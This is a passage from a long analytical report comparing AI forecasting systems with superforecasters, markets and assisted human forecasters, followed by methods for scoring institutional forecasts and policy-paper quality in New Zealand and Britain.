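The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the leading AI systems differed from the superforecasters by more than chance would explain. The top system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Its one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

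None of these results is close to the usual 0.05 significance threshold, so the institute could not reject equal accuracy. This does not show that accuracy is equal, because a test with few questions often fails to separate forecasters who differ. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. On a preliminary board that scores only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

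The institute cautions that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time, that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work to governments, charities and businesses, so it has a commercial reason to dispute claims that AI has even matched them. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares constantly improving machines with human forecasts from two years earlier. Those forecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, adds that they faced many questions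 under severe time pressure. The company says that about eight people answered each question on average, while even its cheapest commissions use 16 or more.

These are good reasons to think that superforecasters could have done better, but they don't show by how much. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the comparison sets single models against the median of a crowd, which favours the humans because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member. This complaint applies less to systems such as Cassi's, which already combine several models.

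Good Judgment also gives a reason to wait before trusting early rankings, which can change as more questions resolve. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April three of them had fallen below.

Its most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, received those prices along with its questions. Its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price. This is a reason to ask how much of any entry's score comes from the market price, though it isn't direct evidence about Cassi's system.

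A new round of human forecasts could settle some of this. The institute planned one for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by the start of December. Good Judgment argues that a new round like the last one would only produce another set of forecasts that goes out of date. It proposes a continuing contest with updates, varied question types and topics chosen by decision-makers.

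### What a forecaster adds to the market price

For each market question, AI systems and superforecasters could see the market price from ten days before forecasts were due. Dominus measured how well a forecaster would do by copying that price. The benchmark measures a question's difficulty using the price on the due date, which nobody had seen when the questions went out.

A forecaster who submitted the due-date price would have the same error as the market, so d would be zero and the index would be 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or about 72.3. The price that forecasters saw was older and slightly less accurate. On 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older one had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Adding the difference of 0.0076 to C gives an index of 70.93 for anyone who submits the price they saw, so any entry below 70.93 would have scored higher by copying that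 price.

These are the scores on market questions as of 11 August 2026, according to Dominus:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price shown, copied unchanged | 70.93 |
| The market price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

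The baseline models, which lack the tools and additional software of the leading entries, got almost all of their apparent skill from the market price, and their adjustments made it slightly less accurate. Superforecasters used the price too, and one wrote that the market's 36% estimate seemed about right.

Dominus then tested all 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, the program randomly resampled the questions 2,000 times to estimate how much the entry's average adjusted score might vary by luck. With a 95% interval, a forecaster with no real edge will appear to beat the market about one time in forty, so 527 tests are likely to produce some false winners. Dominus therefore used a standard correction meant to keep false findings to 5% of all findings. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

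Dominus describes the 442 as having done worse than the price they were shown, but the test doesn't establish this. It uses the adjusted score, which subtracts the error of the due-date price, and that price reflected ten more days of news. On a simpler count, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than the older price's 70.93. Most entries therefore still didn't improve on the price they saw, but a corrected test would probably find fewer than 442 significantly worse. The correction would also increase the superforecasters' lead from 0.017 to about 0.025, if their questions were typical. Whether anyone reliably beats the price they were shown remains open.

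Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters are significantly ahead of even the newer price, by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040, p = 0.004) and 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035, p = 0.017) respectively. Dominus argues that these two results don't need the correction because other people had named both entries before the analysis began. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the reference group from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was already leading on much of the same data.

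Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had happened to receive favorable questions. Forecasters generally do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, and half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Adjusting for their mix of questions changed the superforecasters' lead by only 0.0006.

Cassi's system can be on par with the superforecasters even though neither has been shown to beat the market, because these are separate comparisons. The institute compared Cassi's system with the superforecasters. Their leads over the market differ by only 0.005, while the uncertainty around each lead spans more than 0.03, so the difference is too small to tell which forecasts better. Dominus compared each of them with the market. Both leads are small enough that they could still be due to luck after correction for 527 tests.

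A test on interest rates gave a similar result for AI. Good Judgment reports that the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024. The AI system matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. But a correct 100% forecast scores only 0.0064 better than a 92% forecast on the Brier scale, so it takes many such decisions to show an advantage.

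If a market already trades on export restrictions, the wheat ministry gains little from an AI system that repeats the market's price, and such a system cannot show when the market is wrong. But most questions that ministries face have no market. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. An AI system that matched good forecasters at that price would be valuable even if no system ever beat a market, but it would have to match them on questions that have no market price to copy.

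### Live contests with people

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of ForecastBench's problems. Its professional forecasters (Pros) answer the same new questions as the bots. In the early 2026 contest, ten Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. Bots had to answer within the last hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so that a bot could not make the team through luck on the shared ones.

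On a yes/no question that resolves as yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability divided by the Pro team's. Over 99 questions, the bots averaged −1.25, roughly equivalent to giving the correct answer 79% when the Pros gave it 80%. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros' lead could easily have been luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03, equivalent to about 65% against the Pros' 80%.

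The gap was smaller still in the summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports an average of −0.26, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Only four Pros beat every individual bot, compared with nine of the ten in spring. In July, Good Judgment cited these contests as evidence that the Pros led by a large margin. That fairly described the results up to mid-2025, but not the more recent ones.

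Adding more bots to the team did not improve its forecasts. A combination of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, because the weaker bots made the combined forecast less accurate.

This is stronger evidence than ForecastBench provides that bots and people forecast about equally well, because the people were up to date, could work together and answered the same questions as the bots. But it only covers events a few months away. It is also hard to weigh the bots' advantages against their disadvantages. For example, they could read far more than the people but had much less time.

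An AI system first won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone, on 5 September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Entrants scored more the closer their forecasts were to the right answer and the longer they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, says building it took under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. It beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

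The win shows that an inexpensive AI system can forecast a broad set of public events over four months as well as committed human competitors. The best human forecasters don't necessarily enter, though, so it doesn't show that AI has overtaken them. With hundreds of entrants, the winner was probably lucky as well as good. A bot can also revise its forecasts at any hour, which helps when points depend on being right early. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, a cautious view from a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen and whose associates did well in an earlier Cup. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), so nobody yet knows whether the result will repeat.

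AI companies also cite betting profits, which would be direct evidence of beating the market if they weren't due to luck. FutureSearch gained 6% between June and September on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market, by betting where its system disagreed with the price, but a gain of that size over one summer could be luck. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into more than $1.9 million in seven months, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and it came to public notice because it was so unusual. Judging either result would require the complete trading records of everyone who bet with similar systems, including those who lost.

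### Where the evidence is weak or missing

ForecastBench uses only yes/no questions. Metaculus also includes numeric and multiple-choice questions, but its sample of each is small. Neither contest tests whether an AI system can choose what to ask. Good Judgment found in trial runs that models wrote questions that were ambiguous or relied on data that did not exist. The founder of Mantic, another forecasting start-up, told Hürriyet Daily News that the most advanced models can now write their own questions. Both companies have a commercial interest in the matter, and no public test shows which is right. Choosing the right question matters to a ministry because an accurate forecast of the wrong supplier's exports would not have saved it any money.

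Conditional forecasts are closer than ordinary ones to what policymakers need. The ministry would ask how likely a price rise is if it fills its silos in April, and how likely if it doesn't. In 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten reported conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, which had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Staff expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test. The size of the weakness is unclear because this is a second-hand report of work in progress.

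These questions are also hard to score, because an evaluator can check only the forecast for the choice that the ministry actually makes. (Trials of actual policies offer one way round this, since they produce outcomes for both choices.)

Even an accurate conditional forecast may mislead someone who wants to know about causes. Suppose the ministry tends to buy early when it has heard rumours of a shortage. Prices will then rise more often after early purchases, and a good forecaster will predict this, even though the purchases did not cause the rise. To isolate the effect of buying early, the forecaster would have to compare buying early with not doing so, both when there are rumours and when there are none. Ten yes/no background factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI system. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company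 already does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

The institute is trying to test causal forecasts with Freeciv, an open version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times to see that decision's effect, which they can never observe in real politics. A good result would show that a system can tell causes from coincidences inside the game, but the system might still fail to identify which factors matter to a wheat market.

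Long-range forecasts are mostly untested because researchers have to wait for the answers. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but those that have resolved are mostly short-term. At least one study, mentioned by Astral Codex Ten, covers human forecasts over twenty-five years, but it did not test AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers only about three years of human forecasts. Superforecasters and subject experts were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions it examines, which they answered in 2022 and which had resolved by mid-2025. A forecaster at Mantic told the Hindustan Times that people probably still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked.

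Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year.

A single miss of that kind proves little, because about one in twenty events forecast at 5% should happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor forecasting, but how much stronger depends on whether the mistakes are independent. If one error about the pace of AI explains them all, they are closer to one failed forecast than to many. Some researchers take that view and expect the record to improve. Others suspect that the usual method fails in this field. Good forecasters start from how often similar things happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when change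 is accelerating.

Asking an AI system to assume faster AI progress does not seem to solve the problem. Institute staff said the system then raises its probabilities on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies. An official could ask which safety policy would work best if very capable AI arrived by 2030. Answering would require both conditional forecasting and forecasting AI progress, two of the abilities for which the evidence is weakest.

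## Testing whether people and institutions forecast better with AI

An AI system can match the best human forecasters without making the officials who use it any better informed. They may ignore its forecasts, follow them on the wrong questions, or overrule accurate ones. To find out whether the system helps, an evaluator has to score people with the system, similar people without it and, ideally, the system alone. Without the system's own score, the evaluator can't tell whether people improved on its answers or made them worse.

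### Experiments on assisted forecasters

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, analysed forecasts by 991 people from an online research platform. In November 2023, each person forecast six numbers for the end of the year, including the rouble's exchange rate and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea in December. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and randomly gave each person one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model. One of these was told to reason like a superforecaster, and the other was told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group's chatbot ran on an older, weaker model and was told not to forecast.

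People with the superforecasting assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the biased assistant had errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

Surprisingly, the biased assistant helped even though its own forecasts were poor. When the researchers asked it directly, its figure for migrant arrivals was nearly six times the true number, while the superforecasting assistant's was 20% too high. The biased assistant's figure for commercial flights was 46% too high, yet its users had the smallest average error on that question, so they can't simply have copied it. Talking a question through may help even when the suggested number is bad, or the assistant may have given better numbers in conversation, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

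The experiment had only six questions, so a single one could change the result. Without the outlier, a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, and the difference between them became statistically significant. The researchers had not planned this analysis. The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment measured the benefit of a better AI system over a worse one. The participants were members of the public, who probably had more to gain than professional forecasters would.

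The average effect may hide large differences between users. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot study in Berkeley, California, with 78 people in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen had access to one of four language models. Each team discussed ten questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and each member entered a separate forecast. Ming then sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they had used it.

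| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone (average of four) | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

The nine people who used the model to check their own guess did worse than someone who answered 50% every time. The nine who reasoned back and forth with it did better than any of the models alone. This second group scored slightly worse than the market, although Ming writes that they matched or exceeded it. The 42 people with AI had an average Brier score of about 0.136, a little better than people without AI and much worse than the models.

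These results justify a larger study, but not reorganising a ministry. Ming sorted people after the fact, and those who reasoned well with the model were also more curious and intellectually humble, so their accuracy may not have come from how they used it. Teammates discussed the questions with each other, so nine people could amount to as few as three independent cases. Ming also excluded one participant whose Brier score was negative. A Brier score is an average of squares and cannot be negative, which suggests an error in the data.

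In a side experiment, another 30 people used a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. The share who reasoned back and forth rose from 21% to 30%, but people who would otherwise have adopted the model's answer did no better than people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10, so an office would have trouble getting staff to keep using it.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) makes the strongest case for leaving people out of forecasting. In the study, AI models and people predicted which of 30 technology ventures then raising money on Kickstarter would raise the most. A group of 346 managers compared the ventures in pairs, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30. Everyone worked from the same 500-word summaries. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final result, compared with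 0.45 for the best investor and 0.19 for the managers as a group. Combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's lowered the model's correlation to 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which having people check a much better machine makes its forecasts worse.

However, the researchers blended finished rankings, and nobody in the study worked with an AI system. They say that their results do not rule out gains from working together. They also could identify the best model only after the ventures had closed. When they repeated the test on 26 other ventures, the order of the models in the two tests had a correlation of about 0.54, so an office that picked the best model from an earlier test would often, but not always, have a good one.

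The choice of score mattered too. The five ventures the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's picks raised 50%. The managers were worse at ranking the whole list but better at spotting the few large successes, which is what an investor would care about.

### When people and AI do better together

Complementarity means that a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. Most experiments can't detect it because they never score the AI system by itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments that scored people alone, the AI system alone and both together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07, where Hedges' g is the gap between two averages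 divided by the typical spread of scores). Combinations tended to do better than the best performer alone when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI system.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but combinations still did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second comparison uses only 171 results, because few experiments had tested the AI system alone. It shows that more capable models haven't solved the problem, but its estimate overlaps with the 2024 one, so it doesn't show that combinations have got worse.

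The new analysis also suggests a remedy, because combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. The results vary widely and cover many kinds of task besides forecasting, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that the average applies to any one office. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A smaller problem is that "the better partner" means whichever scored higher in the experiment. When the two are about equally good, the higher scorer was probably a little lucky, so the combination looks worse than it is.

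Research on forecasting shows that a less accurate partner can still help. Suppose the wheat ministry's forecasters give two events chances of 90% and 50%, and an AI system gives them 40% and 10%. The first event happens and the second does not. The ministry's Brier score is 0.13 and the system's is 0.185, which is worse. But the average of their forecasts, 65% and 30%, scores 0.106, which is better than either. Averaging helps here because the system's lower numbers improve the ministry's second forecast, which was much too high, more than they worsen its first.

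Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general rule. Let e be the existing forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and d the model's forecast minus the existing one. Then:

M = average of d × e, and A = average of d²

Best weight on the model = −M / A

Reduction in Brier score = M² / A

In the example, M is −0.075 and A is 0.205, so the best weight on the AI system is 37% and the Brier score falls by 0.027. The improvement depends on whether the system disagrees with the existing forecast in the right direction when that forecast is wrong, and the system's own accuracy doesn't appear in the formula.

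Tiwari and colleagues tested four language models on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but a weighted combination of model and existing forecasts scored 3.4% better than the existing forecasts alone (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The models contributed more where few people had traded or forecast, which is encouraging for ministries, whose questions seldom have active markets. Showing a model the existing forecast before it answered roughly halved its contribution. An office should therefore get the AI system's forecast before showing it the office's own.

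The gain was small, and the models answered the questions after the events had happened. The researchers chose models whose training data ended at least a month before each forecast date, but they can't rule out that some answers leaked through. The method also has to learn from resolved questions, and it leaves the existing forecast unchanged until it has 150 of them. A ministry that makes one forecast a month would need more than twelve years to reach that number.

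Without such a record, an official doesn't know how much weight to give an AI system. Byun and Wilder (2026) prove in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that this uncertainty alone can prevent a perfectly rational person from being sure of a benefit, especially when the person and the system tend to make the same errors. Byun and Wilder found this tendency in forecasting data.

### If the people add nothing, has competence risen?

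Suppose a ministry's officials score 0.15 alone and 0.10 with an AI system that scores 0.06 by itself, where lower scores are better. One answer is that competence has clearly risen, because the term describes what institutions can do rather than what their staff could do unaided, and the ministry now has better forecasts. A weather forecast is just as useful to a ministry whose own staff couldn't have produced it. This answer compares officials using AI with officials working without it.

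The opposite answer is that the ministry bought a better forecast and then made it worse. Its officials can't tell when the system is right, so they probably can't tell when it is wrong either. The improvement will last only while the system keeps forecasting well on the questions they face, and their own skills may fade meanwhile.

The first answer is right about the ministry's current forecasts, and the second identifies what could undo the gain. An evaluator should count the result as a gain in competence if people would notice the system failing. To check this, the evaluator could slip deliberately faulty forecasts into an exercise and count how many the officials reject. Schoenegger and colleagues ran something close to this test when they gave people a biased assistant, and its users did surprisingly well. If the officials fail, the ministry could stop them from adjusting individual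 forecasts and give them other work. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that people may contribute most by choosing the questions, gathering the information and acting on the forecasts.

### Scoring an institution over time

Experiments last hours or weeks, but many institutions have published or archived forecasts for years, including central banks' inflation projections, the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts and intelligence estimates. An evaluator can compare the average error before and after staff began using AI, using only forecasts that look equally far ahead. Statistical offices revise growth figures for years, so the evaluator has to decide in advance which release to score the forecasts against.

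The next step is to compare the errors with those of a naive forecast, such as one that assumes growth will be the same as last year. In this invented example, a central bank adopts an AI system at the end of year 4.

| Year | Growth (%) | Bank's forecast | Bank's error | Naive forecast | Naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
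| 3 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The bank's average error fell from 1.2 to 0.3 percentage points after it adopted AI, but the bank had not become better at forecasting. The error fell because the economy became more stable. The naive error also fell, from 2.0 to 0.5, and the bank's error was 60% of the naive error in both periods. In every year, the bank foresaw 40% of the change in growth.

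This check can also understate an AI system's value. In a very calm economy, most of the remaining movement may be noise that nobody could forecast. The bank would then barely beat the naive forecast, even if its AI system were useful.

An evaluator can also compare the first bank with peers that did not adopt AI. When calmer conditions shrink everyone's errors, the evaluator should compare proportional changes. Suppose the average error of one such peer, a second bank, fell from 1.6 to 0.4 over the same years. Both banks' errors fell by 75%, but the second bank's fell by 1.2 points and the first bank's by 0.9, so a simple difference-in-differences calculation would wrongly imply that AI made the first bank 0.3 points worse. The second bank's staff may also read the first bank's forecasts, which would hide a real effect. The International Monetary Fund provides many more forecasts because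 it covers so many countries, but a worldwide recession makes most of them wrong at once.

If economic projections improve, there is little reason to assume that a language model caused the improvement. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that current evidence does not show that language models extrapolate series of numbers better than specialised forecasting models. They think language models are most useful when relevant news, such as a policy announcement, has not yet affected the numbers.

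Intelligence estimates take more work to score because analysts write them in prose. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities, extracted from reports that a Canadian intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014) identifies the unit as the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which briefs government leaders. Experts determined what had happened after the forecasts were made. The analysts' probabilities were on the correct side of 50% for 94% of the forecasts, and their Brier score was 0.074.

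Mandel and Barnes split that score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty depends only on the share of events that happened, o, and equals o × (1 − o). If the region became calmer and that share fell from 40% to 10%, uncertainty would fall from 0.24 to 0.09, and the Brier score of analysts who only stated the average rate would fall by the same amount. An evaluator can allow for this by dividing discrimination by uncertainty, which gives 76% for the Canadian analysts. The analysts' forecasts predate modern language models, so they can serve as a baseline but can't show the effect of AI.

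They also show how much an office can improve without AI. The analysts were too cautious, and events they considered likely happened more often than they said. Mandel and Barnes tried a simple conversion table that, for example, turned 75% into 90% and 90% into 100%. It reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points, although they tested it on the same forecasts they had fitted it to. An office that introduced AI and a conversion table together could easily attribute the table's improvement to AI.

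Choosing which forecasts to score is another source of error. About 16% of the forecasts had no numerical probability because the analysts used words such as "could" or "might", and about a fifth of the numerical ones had no clear outcome. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study of forecasts expressed in words, Mandel and Barnes (2017) could score only 2,013 out of 3,622. If AI drafting tools lead analysts to write more precisely, more forecasts will be scorable, and the evaluator will be comparing different kinds of forecast from before and after the tools were adopted.

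Vague reports are hard to score for accuracy, even when readers estimate the probabilities a report implies. According to *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, these estimates correlate strongly with the readers' own forecasts, so the score may partly reflect the readers' views.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence services don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, so few have a baseline for measuring AI's effect. Some analysts think they shouldn't track it. MITRE, an American research organisation, quotes analysts who say that policymakers need understanding and options more than accurate forecasts, and that a warning issued only once analysts are confident comes too late. These are good reasons not to judge an intelligence service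 by accuracy alone, but without tracking accuracy, a government would need another way to learn whether AI had made its forecasts better or worse.

### Who uses AI forecasts

Most of what is known about uptake comes from companies that sell forecasts. One of Preseen's founders told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy, because they can act fast when they expect to make money. Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation in its sector might develop, and has also worked for the British government. None of these accounts describes a forecast changing a decision.

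Sales to hedge funds are also weak evidence about collective decisions. A fund that trades on a better forecast often profits at another trader's expense. More accurate prices may benefit the public, but only if someone uses them to make a better decision.

Governments have a harder time using forecasts than funds do. A fund that thinks a contract is too cheap can buy it. An official who learns that an export restriction is 80% likely also needs to know why, what would change the figure, and how likely the restriction would be under the other policies being considered. *Telling the Future* argues that the difficulty of answering these questions has held forecasting back more than inaccuracy has, because putting every alternative to a panel of people is usually too slow and expensive. AI systems could answer these questions cheaply, but many of the answers would be conditional forecasts, for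 which the evidence of accuracy is much weaker.

An institution could easily measure how much its officials rely on AI forecasts. Officials would write down their own probability before seeing the AI forecast and a revised one afterwards. An official who moves from 40% to 60% after seeing a forecast of 80% has moved halfway towards it. Over a few hundred questions, the institution could see how far officials move and whether they move more when the AI system is right. If they move just as far when it is wrong, they are deferring to it without judging it. The institution should also record the office's combined forecast, because AI advice can make individuals more accurate but the group less accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites an experiment with this result, but Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign of it.

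## Judging whether policy analysis has improved

Officials usually receive forecasts as part of a paper that describes a problem, compares ways of dealing with it and recommends one. The wheat ministry's paper might argue that export restrictions are likely, that filling the silos would cost 10 million, and that the minister should buy in April. An evaluator can ask experienced readers to grade the paper, or can check its predictions against what happened. Readers can grade any paper as soon as it is written, but they may mistake good writing for good analysis. Checking predictions avoids that mistake, but it can take years, and many papers contain few predictions precise enough to check.

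### New Zealand's scoring panels

New Zealand requires its government agencies to grade a sample of their policy papers every year and publish the average score. The *Policy Quality Framework* (2025), from the Policy Project, a unit in the prime minister's department, sets out four standards divided into sixteen elements. "Context" covers earlier advice and why the minister is getting the paper now. "Analysis" covers how the problem is defined, the evidence, the options (including doing nothing), the effects on Māori and the limits of the work. "Advice" requires a clear and frank recommendation with its risks, and "action" requires next steps and a plan for monitoring results.

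Graders give each paper a score out of five, with half points allowed:

| Score | Level | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unacceptable | Lacks basic information and creates a serious risk of a poor decision |
| 2 | Poor | Explains the issue but has serious gaps |
| 3 | Acceptable | Could support a decision, with some shortfalls |
| 4 | Good | Meets all the relevant standards |
| 5 | Outstanding | Meets all the standards and adds something extra |

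Under the Policy Project's *A guide for panels assessing policy advice papers* (2025), an agency draws a random sample of the year's papers, spread across teams, ministers and types of paper. The suggested minimum is 50 papers for a large agency and 5 to 10 for a small one. Three to five panel members read the papers separately and give each one a provisional score. They then meet, agree on a single score for each paper, and compare the results to check whether papers with the same score are equally good. Members who served in an earlier round also compare the papers with those that got the same score in that round.

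Panels are not allowed to raise a paper's score because its author was short of time. AI may help most when a deadline is close, and making allowances for rushed papers would hide some of that improvement.

The panels are not blind, however. They can ask the author's manager for background and invite the author to the discussion. Members often work for the agency they are grading, although anyone who helped write a paper should abstain from scoring it. The agency also has a published target, such as an average of 3.5. An agency that had just bought an AI system would therefore have reason to find that its papers had improved, both to meet the target and to justify the purchase.

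The New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, an outside consultancy, has also graded agencies' papers for more than 25 years. Yeabsley (2025), in *Building a Working Relationship*, examines about sixteen years of its scores and finds little sign of lasting improvement, despite training, guidance and a government reform programme. Until 2019, the yearly average stayed between 7 and 7.5 on the institute's old scale. From 2020 to 2024, on the five-point scale, it stayed in the acceptable range and if anything fell slightly. Fewer papers scored below 3, but fewer also scored 4 or more, and over 40% scored exactly 3.5.

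Chatbots became widely available in the middle of that second period, and average scores did not visibly rise. This is only weak evidence that AI did not help. The averages do not separate papers written with AI from the rest, the mix of agencies changed from year to year, and Yeabsley says workload and changing assessment standards may have affected the scores. The institute also changed its scoring scale in 2019, which makes the earlier years hard to use as a baseline.

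Even with a fixed scale, small samples make it hard to detect changes from year to year. If individual papers typically differ from the average by half a point, an agency that grades 50 papers a year can rule out chance at the usual 5% level only if the average changes by at least about 0.2 points. With 10 papers a year, the change has to be more than 0.4. The panel's standard can also drift. If AI raised every paper by half a point, the average score might not change if the panel mostly compared the year's papers with each other. An agency could detect this by adding some papers from five years ago to the sample, without telling the panel which ones they are, and checking whether they still get their old scores.

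### Verdicts on impact assessments

Some governments have independent bodies that review impact assessments, the documents in which a department sets out the expected costs and benefits of a new law. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee rates each assessment green (fit for purpose) or red (not fit for purpose), and it can send an inadequate first version back for revision.

The rating of a department's first submission is a better indicator of its own ability than the rating after outside scrutiny. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments since 2023. The committee rated 70% of them green (fit for purpose) when departments first submitted them, and 95% green after its scrutiny. If AI helped departments to write better assessments, the final figure could rise by at most five percentage points,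 but the first could rise by up to 30. An evaluator would also have to check that the mix of departments had not changed, because the committee found half of the Home Office's first submissions unfit for purpose, compared with one in seven from the Department for Transport.

Over a longer period, British assessments appear to have got worse. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC examines how the quality of Government analysis has changed over time* (2025) compares assessments from before April 2022 with those from April 2024 onwards. The share with good or satisfactory ratings changed as follows:

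| Part of the assessment | Before April 2022 | Since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale and options | 84% | 71% |
| Costs and benefits | 90% | 76% |
| Wider impacts | 75% | 59% |
| Plans for monitoring and evaluation | 63% | 71% |

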